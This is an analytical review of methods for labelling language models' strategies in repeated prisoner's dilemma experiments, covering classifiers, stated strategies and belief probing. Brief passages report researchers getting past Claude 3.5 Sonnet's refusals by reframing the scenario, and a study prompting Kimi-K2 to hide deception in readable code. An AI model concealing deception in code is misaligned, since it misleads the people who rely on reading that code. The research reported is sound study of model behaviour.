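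The other description was an SFEM score for each of eight strategies, chosen because they cover most human play in earlier experiments. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best matched the grudger when the opponent cooperated less than about 60 per cent of the time, and above that level they best matched always cooperate. Llama 3 best matched the grudger at every level of opponent cooperation.

These scores differ from the shares in the formula above. Fontana and colleagues calculated them for each game, averaged them, and write that they don't have to add up to 1. In standard SFEM the shares must add up to 1, and fitting them to a single game gives the best-matching strategy a share of 1. Fontana and colleagues also describe comparing the model's moves with the sequence each strategy would generate against the same opponent, which suggests that they simulated whole games. The scores are best read as measures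 of similarity and shouldn't be compared with the percentages for GPT-5.2.

Llama 2's two labels also can't both be its strategy, because the model could learn its opponent's cooperation rate only from the history of play. A single rule, to cooperate if the opponent has cooperated in more than about two-thirds of recent rounds, could explain both labels. This fits the steep rise in Llama 2's cooperation when the opponent's rate was between 0.6 and 0.7. The list of candidate strategies had no such rule, so one strategy could have looked like a switch between two.

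In the more hostile games, very few moves distinguish a grudger from always defect. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a grudger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the other 98.

Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 "exploitative" because it cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time even with opponents that nearly always cooperated. However, it cooperated almost every time when the opponent always did. A grudger, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, would show the same jump in cooperation. In a 100-round game, it would cooperate in every round against an opponent that never defects, but in only about ten rounds against one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, because that opponent's first defection comes in round ten on average.

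"Grudger" and "exploitative" describe the same moves but suggest different motives. The evidence for exploitation is weak, since Llama 3 cooperated with the opponent that was easiest to exploit. Its defections against the random opponents were also the best way to follow the prompt, because random opponents never retaliate. On that view, the more cooperative Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were worse at earning points.

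The choice to show ten rounds also affected the labels. With the whole history in the prompt, Llama 2 stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defected, but later gradually resumed and was cooperating fully after round 50. With ten rounds it kept defecting, which the researchers considered the only logical response, so they used ten for the remaining experiments. The grudger label therefore describes Llama 2 under a setting chosen partly because it made the model defect consistently. The other two models played much the same with either history length.

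### Classifiers trained on synthetic games

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to label ten-round games, as part of a study of how stakes and language affect play. They built the classifier as follows:

1. A program generated 10,000 artificial games of ten rounds against a random opponent, with 2,500 games each for always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.
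2. It added noise, so that each move had either no chance or a 5 per cent chance of departing from the strategy.
3. The researchers trained several classifiers to recover the strategy from the moves, and chose an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward.
4. They gave the LSTM the real games. It assigned a probability to each of the four labels, and they accepted a label if its probability was at least 0.9.

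The real games paired GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large agents. The prompt assigned each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, so the labels partly reflect that instruction. The 1,800 games produced 3,600 records, one per player in each game.

Huynh and colleagues report 98.4 per cent accuracy for their neural network on artificial games with 5 per cent noise. In an appendix, they give about 94 per cent at the same noise level, and the higher figure comes from 80,640 test games, many more than the 10,000 they describe generating. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 98.0 per cent. The small gap isn't surprising, because when four equally common strategies generate the games and the noise is known, no classifier can do better on average than choosing the strategy with the highest likelihood. The neural network is therefore at best a good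 approximation to the SFEM formula.

With the 0.9 cut-off, the LSTM alone left 31.7 per cent of the records unlabelled. Huynh and colleagues then applied fixed matching rules to these records, which reduced the unlabelled share to 19 per cent. The rules allow tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift to miss up to 10 per cent of the moves after round one. In a ten-round game that is 0.9 of a move, so they allow no misses. The record C,D,D followed by seven cooperations gets no label from the rules, even though two of the four strategies miss only one move.

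This strictness is more of a problem when players know which round is last. If two players cooperate for nine rounds and one of them defects in round ten, that player's record fails the rules for all four strategies, although it is easy to describe in words. The players in this experiment knew there would be ten rounds, and in most conditions they defected more often in the last two.

### Records with more than one label

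About a quarter of the labelled records, 712 out of 2,914, received more than one label. A record of constant mutual cooperation, for example, fits always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Huynh and colleagues count such a record once for each label, so the 2,914 records become 3,828 entries in their totals.

This greatly affects the tit-for-tat results. Their percentages and counts imply about 806 tit-for-tat entries, of which 590 come from records that also have another label. The table compares their published shares with the shares that remain if these ambiguous records are excluded, and with their own hidden Markov model check, averaged over the three stake levels. All figures are percentages.

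| Strategy | Published shares | Records with one label only | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 29.1 | 41.3 | 45.6 |
| Always defect | 25.9 | 26.2 | 35.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 21.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 24.0 | 22.7 | 10.5 |

Huynh and colleagues' own counts show that removing the ambiguous records cuts the tit-for-tat share by more than half and adds 12 percentage points to always cooperate, although they write that it changes the shares by only a couple of points. They also conclude that strategies which respond to the opponent account for nearly half of play, but the figure is about 19 per cent in the hidden Markov model they fitted to all 3,600 records.

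The most common combination, always defect with tit-for-tat, shouldn't occur under the published rules. In round one, always defect requires defection and tit-for-tat requires cooperation, yet 291 records have both labels. Either the program used different rules or these labels came from another part of the procedure.

The differences are even larger for three small open-weight models that played thirty-round games. At the three levels of stakes that both experiments share, the combined procedure gives tit-for-tat 41 per cent of the labels, while the matching rules alone give it no more than 2.5 per cent at any level. Some of this gap probably comes from how each analysis counts ambiguous records.

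Changing the cut-off has little effect on the strategy shares by comparison. When Huynh and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.95, the labelled share of the main records fell from 91 to 75.5 per cent, but each strategy's share moved by less than about one percentage point. This is evidence that the results don't depend on the exact cut-off, though every version used the same four labels and counting method.

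### A missing grudger and unfamiliar opponents

The classifier can't label any record "grudger", because that strategy isn't among its four labels. Raising the cut-off doesn't necessarily help, because the LSTM divides its confidence among those four, and a grudger's moves can match one of them exactly. They match tit-for-tat if the opponent always defects, and win-stay lose-shift if the opponent defects once and then cooperates.

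GPT-4 played like a grudger against the opponent that defects once. Akata and colleagues called it unforgiving, but Huynh and colleagues' rules would label its play win-stay lose-shift, a strategy usually regarded as good at repairing cooperation. Adding the grudger to their list of strategies would produce a tie, which would at least show that the recorded play can't distinguish the two strategies.

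More labels also make the task harder. With a fifth strategy, the LSTM's overall score on artificial games fell from 0.984 to 0.83, and the share of real records it could label at the 0.9 cut-off fell from 68.3 to 58.5 per cent. The high accuracy for four labels therefore depends partly on leaving out strategies that are hard to distinguish.

The opponents in the artificial games also behave differently from those in the real ones. A random opponent that cooperates half the time makes the same move throughout the first nine rounds in only about 0.4 per cent of the training games. Language models playing each other often settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Near-constant play of either kind accounts for 493 of the 2,914 labelled records, or about 17 per cent.

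The reported accuracy therefore comes from games that are much easier to classify than many of the real ones. The LSTM's confidence is also hard to interpret on these unfamiliar games. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate it, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the label is right nine times out of ten.

A better test would have each candidate strategy, including the grudger, play against the recorded moves of the models' real opponents. The researcher could then measure how often the classifier recovers the right strategy from those games. The test would be imperfect because an opponent might have moved differently against another player, but it would include the long runs of cooperation and defection that random opponents almost never produce.

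## Asking the model for its rule

Every method of labelling recorded play depends on which situations came up in the game. An experimenter can instead ask the model directly, either by describing each possible outcome of the last round and asking for the next move, or by having the model write a complete strategy before any game begins.

### The strategy method in economics

Reinhard Selten described this approach, which economists call the strategy method, in 1967. Brandts and Charness (2011) explain in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that Selten's participants first played the game in the ordinary way. Once they understood it well, each wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on.

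People's stated strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma seem fairly trustworthy. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) found that most strategies their participants chose were always defect, tit-for-tat or the grudger. Statistical estimates from the round-by-round moves recovered the stated strategies fairly well. Their earlier working paper, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, reports that asking for strategies had a negligible effect on behaviour.

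However, Brandts and Charness found that across a wider range of games, people punish significantly more often when they respond directly than when they state their choices in advance. A person's stated strategy can therefore look more lenient than their actual play.

*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* argues that stating a strategy is strategically equivalent to playing the game if both earn the same payoffs, apart from a change of scale. A language model earns nothing for answering a hypothetical question about the last round, so this argument doesn't show that its answers will match its play.

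### Five situations, fifty answers each

Pal and colleagues used their neutral L-and-R prompt to get fifty answers from each of five models in each of the five memory-one situations. Each question was a separate request, so the only history it included was at most one reported outcome. The table shows how often each model cooperated and the label the researchers gave it.

| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Label |
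|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grudger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Near win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

In ordinary play, all five would usually settle into mutual cooperation and look alike. The questions reveal their differences without requiring a suitable opponent.

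Choosing a label is still a problem. Claude and GPT-4o match a known strategy exactly, but the other three models don't. Gemini's probability of cooperating after DD is 0.42, which is closer to the grudger's 0 than to win-stay lose-shift's 1. In a later experiment, Pal and colleagues list the same 0.42 and label Gemini a grudger. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates equally often after CD and DD, but Llama cooperated about twice as often after DD as after CD. Rounding each of Llama's numbers to 0 or 1 gives Forgiver, but the five probabilities are more informative than any of these names.

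Fifty identical answers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5, so a model may have just repeated one answer to the same prompt fifty times. Their confidence interval for 50 out of 50 is 0.93 to 1, but it covers only chance variation under that exact prompt.

### Are the stated rules equilibria?

Pal and colleagues had each model's complete rule, so they could check whether its strategy was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent earns more against it than a copy of itself does. A record of play does not allow this test. For a memory-one strategy, it is enough to check the 32 opponents that respond to each of the five situations with a definite C or D.

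In an endless game, all five strategies passed and were partners. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies from GPT-4o and Llama passed.

Claude's strategy fails by a very small margin. Against Forgiver, a player who always defects alternates between 5 points and 1, because Forgiver defects only in the round after being exploited. This averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, but only because 5 + 1 happens to equal 2 × 3 in the standard payoffs. If there is any chance of the game ending after each round, always defecting does better, because the 5 comes before the 1. With a 1 per cent chance, it averages 3.01. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, since it also defects after CD and cooperates after DD.

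The fifty answers are too few to show whether Llama's strategy is an equilibrium. In an endless game, an opponent could profit by defecting after every round of mutual cooperation and cooperating otherwise, but only if Llama cooperated after CD with a probability above about 0.35. The estimate is 0.26, but its interval runs from 0.16 to 0.40, so the true probability could be above or below that threshold.

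The researchers also entered the stated strategies in tournaments under fifteen versions of the prompt, and Claude's strategy won twelve of them. The margins could be tiny, as with the original prompt, where GPT-5's strategy beat Claude's by 14.9793 to 14.9792. Full cooperation in all five pairings would earn 15. A tournament among such cooperative strategies gives little evidence of which one handles conflict best.

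### Changing the chance of stopping and the payoffs

In theory, a player should become less tolerant as the game becomes more likely to end, and GPT-5's answers follow this pattern. As the stopping probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the number of trials in which it cooperated fell from 43 to 9 after DC and from 50 to 32 after DD.

For Llama, mentioning a stopping probability mattered far more than its value. When the prompt specified only "several rounds", Llama cooperated in 13, 49 and 28 trials after CD, DC and DD. With a stated 1 per cent chance of stopping, all three counts fell to zero, which changes the label from generous tit-for-tat to grudger. So small a chance barely alters the incentives, so the drop seems unlikely to be a response to a shorter expected game.

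GPT-4o's result is unclear because two tables in the supplement conflict. At a stopping probability of 0.01, one table shows GPT-4o cooperating in 17 of 50 trials (0.34) after mutual defection (DD), while another gives a probability of 0.82. The lower figure is closer to a grudger's behaviour and the higher one to win-stay lose-shift, the label that Pal and colleagues use.

They also varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection earned each x. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10 + x, and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore earned x more points in that round, whatever the other player did. The researchers tried every whole number from 0, where a player gives up nothing by cooperating, to 10, where mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection.

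GPT-4o switched from win-stay lose-shift to the grudger strategy once x reached 2. Gemini cooperated in all fifty opening trials at x = 0 but in only five at x = 9. GPT-5 also cooperated less after defections as the cost rose.

Claude remained a Forgiver until x reached 10, although Forgiver becomes a poor rule well before that. At x = 6, a player who always defects against it earns 16 and 6 alternately, an average of 11, while Forgiver averages 3. Llama's behaviour changed as x rose, but erratically. It cooperated after CD in 13 trials at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, 17 at x = 4 and 5 at x = 5. Swings this large are unlikely to be sampling error, and they don't fit a steady decline in forgiveness as x rises.

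### What changes with a second round of history

The one-round prompt leaves out why a defection happened, so it doesn't give a model enough information to classify its own defection as retaliation or as exploitation of a cooperative partner.

Pal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two past rounds in the prompt, which gives 21 situations: the opening, four possible histories in round two, and sixteen after that. The technique was not new, as they describe an earlier study of Llama 2 by Suzuki and Arita that also asked for fifty answers to each two-round history.

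When the prompt showed only one round, GPT-5 never cooperated after being exploited (CD). When the prompt showed two rounds, it cooperated after CD in 46 of 50 trials if it had exploited the other player in the round before. This looks like accepting a deserved punishment, which the one-round prompt could not have shown.

Llama became easier to exploit with the two-round prompt. When the opponent broke a run of mutual cooperation with a single defection, Llama cooperated again in 38 of 50 trials, compared with 13 of 50 after CD in the one-round prompt. An opponent gains by occasionally defecting against such a rule, so Llama's two-round strategy is not an equilibrium.

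For Claude, the two sets of answers predict opposite outcomes in a game where the opponent defects in the first two rounds and cooperates from then on.

| Claude's answers | Predicted moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| With one past round | CDCCC |
| With two past rounds | CDDDD |

Both versions of Claude cooperate in round one and retaliate in round two, which gives CD followed by DD. The opponent then returns to cooperation. Under the one-round answers, Claude cooperates after DD, so the two players return to mutual cooperation. Under the two-round answers, Claude keeps defecting against the cooperative opponent in every later round, because it never cooperated after DD if it had been exploited in the round before.

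A possible error in the prompt makes the second prediction less certain. The printed template gives both players the same score for the most recent round, so after DC the prompt would have shown 5 points for each. This may be only a misprint. An error would not affect the defection in round three, because both players do get 1 point after DD, but it could affect Claude's later defections, which all follow DC.

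### Single rounds and announced endings

Pal and colleagues had models play each other. When the prompt announced ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. Every model cooperated throughout when the prompt instead said "at least 10 rounds". Each pairing played once under each condition, with the full history in the prompt.

A separate single-round test makes the other models' last-round cooperation harder to explain. Its prompt stated that there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all fifty trials, Gemini cooperated in eight, and Llama cooperated in all fifty.

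When the players are told that a game will last ten rounds, the tenth round has the same incentives as a single-round game, because no more rounds follow. Yet Claude and GPT-4o defected in the single-round game and cooperated in the tenth round. They can evidently choose to defect when the prompt says plainly that there will be no more rounds. In round ten, they may have failed to take this into account, or nine rounds of mutual cooperation may have changed their choice. Telling them in round ten that no further interaction will follow would help separate the two explanations.

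### Having the model write a program

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked for complete strategies instead of single moves. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024:

1. The researchers asked each model to describe an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy in words. They collected 25 of each, for every model and style of prompt.
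2. GPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python functions, including Claude's. The researchers checked the code, fixed bugs where the intention was clear and replaced the other faulty strategies.
3. The programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In some matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.
4. The researchers simulated populations of twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes. A player drew a new program with its attitude for each match.

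The populations changed by a *Moran process*. After everyone had played everyone else, the simulation picked one player to copy, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, and the copy replaced a random player. This repeated until all twelve players had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

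With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds against its cooperative ones. The cooperative and neutral strategies hardly differed, cooperating in about 99 per cent of rounds with one another. Most opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may have a cooperative bias, perhaps from training meant to align them with human values, or may have trouble distinguishing cooperative from neutral attitudes. They also noticed that the models used game theory even when the prompt described a trade negotiation and avoided game-theory terms. A model trained on text that praises tit-for-tat might produce it when asked for a sensible strategy, whatever the model's own tendencies.

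Aggressive players usually did badly. In populations that started with four players of each attitude, they took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 per cent with Claude's, well below their 33 per cent share of the starting population.

When a GPT-4o population started with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, the aggressive players took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly their starting share of 67 per cent. This is because aggressive and cooperative players score almost the same at first. Each plays eleven matches, and its total is the sum of its average points per round in each match. An aggressive player meets seven others like itself, two cooperative players and two neutral ones, for a total of 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37. A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one other cooperative player and two neutral ones,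 for a total of 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38. Cooperative players do much better with one another, but at first they meet too few of their own kind to gain an advantage.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and increased the number of simulated populations per condition from 100 to 500. The table compares the two studies' results for the basic prompt, in percentages. The first column shows how often aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones, and the others show how often aggressive players took over.

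| Model | Cooperation by aggressive strategies | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 14 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 4 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 14 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 | 2 | 22 | 52 |

Aggressive players were still at a disadvantage with the newer models, at least without noise. With noise and an aggressive majority, they took over nearly as often as their starting share would predict, so cooperators lost most of their advantage.

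The first column also shows that comparing "aggressive" players from different models means comparing quite different rules. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated with cooperative ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in most rounds.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The evidence for this is thin, because there are only one or two new models from each company, and the two Gemini models differ greatly in the first column. Some of the change between generations could also come from the translation of strategies into Python, since GPT-4o wrote the code for both older models, whereas each newer model's strategies were coded by a model from its own company.

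A program has a clear advantage over a set of answers because it specifies a move for every history, so a researcher can run it to see what it does in situations that would rarely arise. But the experimenters asked for aggression, so an aggressive program is mainly evidence that the model can write one on request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write aggressive programs when the scenario involved academic researchers hiding their findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues stopped the refusals by changing the setting to commercial engineering, but the refusals may have been better evidence of the model's disposition than the programs were.

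### Do stated and played rules agree?

Willis and colleagues collected whole strategies partly because earlier research had found that models play poorly when they choose one move at a time, and could fail to notice even that an opponent was copying their moves. If those findings are right, a model may write a competent tit-for-tat program and still fail to play tit-for-tat. The same findings are therefore a reason to doubt that the collected strategies describe the model's own play.

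The games that Pal and colleagues ran between models are the closest available check on the stated rules, but they covered only the opening move and rounds after mutual cooperation, because every model cooperated until at least round nine. All five models' stated rules included always cooperating after CC, and their play matched this. The games provide no evidence about the stated rules for CD, DC and DD.

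Only Gemini's opening move could have contradicted the stated rule. Gemini cooperated in 41 of 50 opening trials, but in all twelve of its openings in actual games, counting both sides when it played itself. If its true probability of cooperating were 0.82, it would cooperate in all twelve about 9 per cent of the time. This is slight evidence of a difference, and the prompts for the games also gave different information about their length.

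Some answers could affect play only if the model made a mistake. When told to maximise its points, GPT-4o said in 15 of 50 trials that it would cooperate after mutual cooperation. But it always defected in the opening round and after every other outcome, so its rule would never lead to mutual cooperation. Claude's two-round answers include defecting after mutual cooperation if it had been exploited in the round before. That history requires Claude to cooperate immediately after being exploited, which it never did in either version of the experiment. Such answers may still matter in noisy games, but a model's ordinary play can't confirm them.

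A model's explanation of one move during play can't replace a complete rule, because it need not specify what the model would do after any other history. Payne and Alloui-Cros hand-coded more than 5,000 such explanations from their models, recording whether the model considered the game's length and its opponent's likely behaviour.

A model may also have an incentive to misstate its strategy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Kimi-K2 wrote programs that opponents could read before choosing their later strategies. One prompt allowed it to mislead them and told it to build in any deception without revealing it in the code. Researchers should classify such a program by running it against varied opponents, since its description and comments may be part of the deception.

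To test whether Claude's two sets of answers match its play, an experimenter could run repeated games against an opponent that defects twice and then cooperates, showing Claude one past round in some games, two in others and the full history in the rest. If Claude plays C,D,C,C,C with one round and C,D,D,D,D with two, its stated rules predict its play, but the strategy label depends on how much history the prompt contains. If it plays the same way in all three versions, at least one set of answers was wrong about how it would play.

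## Beliefs, comprehension and recall behind a move

A complete and accurate account of a model's rule doesn't explain why the model follows it. A researcher who concludes that a model is selfish because it defected assumes that it knew what kind of opponent it had, understood the rules, and chose the move for its consequences. But the model may have mistaken a reciprocating opponent for a hostile one, or misread the payoffs or the chance of another round. It may also have repeated advice about the prisoner's dilemma from its training text without checking whether the advice suits the game in the prompt.

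A mistaken belief about the opponent alone can reverse a player's move. Suppose a model and tit-for-tat are both defecting, with a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. If the model returns to cooperating, it gets 0 points this round and can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points from the steady cooperation that follows. Defecting in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. Against always defect, cooperating once only loses a point. So two players who care only about points will make opposite moves if one believes the opponent is tit-for-tat and the other believes it is always defect.

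The belief has to be quite lopsided, though. An unsure player can cooperate once, defect in the next round, and learn the opponent's type from its move in that round. This gains about 3.6 points if the opponent is tit-for-tat and loses 1 if it is always defect, so it raises the expected score whenever the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/4.6, or about 22 per cent.

### Mistaking tit-for-tat for always defect

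Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tried to measure a model's belief about its opponent while the model reasoned. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games of thirty rounds, fifty against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy, and asked which action best served the model's long-run interest.

The researchers split each round's reasoning into sentences. After every sentence, they cut off the text and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five types the opponent was and one about whether to cooperate or defect. They read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model write any more. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it.

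| Opponent | Best move | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0.017 | 0.878 | 0.271 | 0.833 |
| Always defect | Defect | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.342 | 0.936 |
| Random | Defect | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.320 | 0.868 |
| Grudger | Cooperate until it retaliates, then defect | 0.097 | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.879 |
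| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.493 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.352 |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where the probability of the best move, cooperation, fell by half. The model's initial 0.71 probability of cooperating with tit-for-tat seems to reflect a general lean towards cooperation that happened to be right, rather than an understanding of that opponent, because the probability was similar against always cooperate (0.73), always defect (0.66) and the random player (0.68). Reasoning then moved the model towards defection against all four, but least against tit-for-tat, so it did distinguish tit-for-tat from the others to some extent.

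The model's average identification of tit-for-tat hardly changed between the start and end of its reasoning within a round, but it worsened over the course of the game. At the end of each round's reasoning, the model's probability for tit-for-tat averaged 0.56 in the first ten rounds, 0.48 in the next ten and 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for always defect. Games also split into two groups, with the model tending to cooperate in rounds where it ended its reasoning with the right type and defecting in the others.

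In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model settled on the wrong type, the correct type had been the most likely answer at some earlier point in the same reasoning. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, when the model reviewed its own defection in round 3. Eight sentences later, the probability had fallen sharply and defection was becoming more likely. The model also expressed confusion less often as games went on, whether or not it was right.

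Some of these errors are excusable, because the ten rounds shown in the prompt could all be mutual defections, which fit tit-for-tat, a provoked grudger and always defect equally well. The player would have to cooperate to find out which strategy it faces.

### Why "selfish" is the wrong word

The model usually defects against a reciprocating opponent. "Defects when it takes its opponent for an unconditional defector" describes those rounds better than "selfish", the label a researcher who saw only the moves might well choose. A selfish player who recognised tit-for-tat would cooperate, because that earns more, whereas this model's defections lost points for both players. If the first description is right, the model should cooperate when the prompt explains that the opponent copies the model's last move.

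The label fits the games against always cooperate much better. In the last ten rounds of those games, the model gave the correct type a probability of almost 1 and defected with a probability of 0.98. It had been asked to serve its own long-run interest, and it took advantage of an opponent that would never retaliate. A cooperation rate would not distinguish these defections from the mistaken ones against tit-for-tat.

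The false belief that the opponent always defects can explain why the model failed to restore cooperation, but not why it defected in the first place. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started every run of mutual defection itself, when the opponent had only ever cooperated. That first defection could have been an attempt at exploitation, a test, or caution about an opponent it didn't yet know.

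Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that, within the reasoning, changes in the belief answer predicted later changes in the action answer better than the reverse, for all five opponents. This is what one would expect if belief drives action, but something else in the text could also change both answers, with the belief answer changing sooner. The questions may also have influenced the result. They list five opponent types that the game prompt never mentions, so the model may have been choosing among hypotheses that it would not have formed unaided.

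Not every model gets stuck in this way. Singh and colleagues report that theirs adjusted within a few rounds when the opponent's strategy changed, although they measured moves, not beliefs.

### What the activations add

The written reasoning may leave out something that affects the move, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its 48 layers as it processes text. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in a given layer affects the model's later output. The result is a ranked list of words, in effect those the model is inclined to produce, including words it never writes.

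In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in these lists 605 tokens before the idea came up in the written reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). Across all the games, the researchers grouped the most common words into seven families and counted the rounds in which a family appeared in the lists but never in the text. This happened in 96.9 per cent of rounds for "vulnerable", "sucker", "naive" and "selfish", 73.9 per cent for words about exploitation and 70.6 per cent for punishment, but only 2.4 per cent for reciprocity.

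These lists suggest that the written reasoning is incomplete, and the researchers take them to show an unspoken fear of exploitation or punishment. If that is right, some of the model's defections were defensive. But a listed word about exploitation could refer to either player exploiting the other. The exploitation family appeared most often against the random player (25.4 per cent of each round's reasoning, on average) and always cooperate (22.7 per cent), and least often against always defect (13.9 per cent). The model could gain most by exploiting the first two and least by exploiting the third, so the pattern fits greed at least as well as fear.

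A word can also appear on a list without affecting the move. Testing this would require suppressing the exploitation words in the activations and checking whether the model went back to cooperating with tit-for-tat. The researchers propose such an experiment but did not run it. They also studied only one mid-sized model, playing opponents whose rules never changed.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did intervene, in an older and smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They compared its activations on two sets of prompts and extracted a single direction, a pattern of activity that they could turn up or down. They set the pattern's strength at one layer, just before the model answered, and higher settings shifted the move from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. The pattern can therefore control the move,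 but it may correspond to a belief about the opponent, a preference, or only a readiness to produce the word "Cooperate". A disguised version of the game can help to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Checking that a model understands the game

A record of play can't reveal a misunderstanding by itself, because any sequence of moves could come from someone who understands the rules and has unusual aims. Fontana and colleagues therefore asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 questions with definite answers:

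- *Rules*: the highest and lowest payoffs in a round, the allowed moves, and each player's payoff for a given pair of moves.
- *History*: the number of the current round, and what each player did and earned in any past round.
- *Totals*: how often each player had chosen each move, and each player's score so far.

They asked the models these questions in every round of three 100-round games against a random opponent. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

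The questions also exposed a fault in an early version of the prompt. Llama 2 did badly on the totals because it had to add up the whole history. After the researchers put the running totals in the prompt, Llama 2's answers became nearly perfect. Without these questions, they might have attributed the effects of bad arithmetic to the model's character.

Good answers make some explanations of a defection unlikely, such as the model having the payoffs backwards or confusing its own moves with the opponent's. They don't show that the model used this knowledge when it chose a move, because the questions replaced the request for a move. After the change to the prompt, the model could also copy the totals. The questions don't cover consequences, such as how an opponent that copies moves would respond to a defection.

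Payne and Alloui-Cros give an example of a model that could state a rule but did not use it. In a tournament where each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, an OpenAI model quoted that figure correctly, then wrote that it would keep cooperating because this "could foster trust". The model would have passed a question about the chance of ending, but a question about the expected number of remaining rounds might have exposed the problem.

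In another game, a Gemini model miscalculated the expected length. It wrote that a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round meant an average of four rounds, but the correct average is 1/0.75, or 1.33. Four rounds is the average when the chance of ending is 25 per cent. The model cooperated, which would have been a sensible opening against tit-for-tat if the game had averaged four rounds, so its cooperation is poor evidence of kindness.

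### Seven tournaments and a famous literature

Language models' training data almost certainly includes accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, in which tit-for-tat did well. Payne and Alloui-Cros concede that the models they studied know a great deal about this literature, but argue that the models reason about the game and don't merely recall what others have written.

Their evidence comes from seven tournaments with the standard payoffs. Six began with two copies each of ten programmed strategies, one OpenAI model and one Gemini model. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them. The first four tournaments combined older or newer models with a 10 or 25 per cent chance that a match would end after each round. The fifth raised this chance to 75 per cent, and the sixth kept putting a random player back into the population.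 The seventh consisted mostly of language models, including Claude 3 Haiku. The models made 31,949 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

The researchers summarise each model's play as a "strategic fingerprint", which is how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives the newer pair's fingerprints as the chance of the game ending rose.

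| Model | Chance of ending | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
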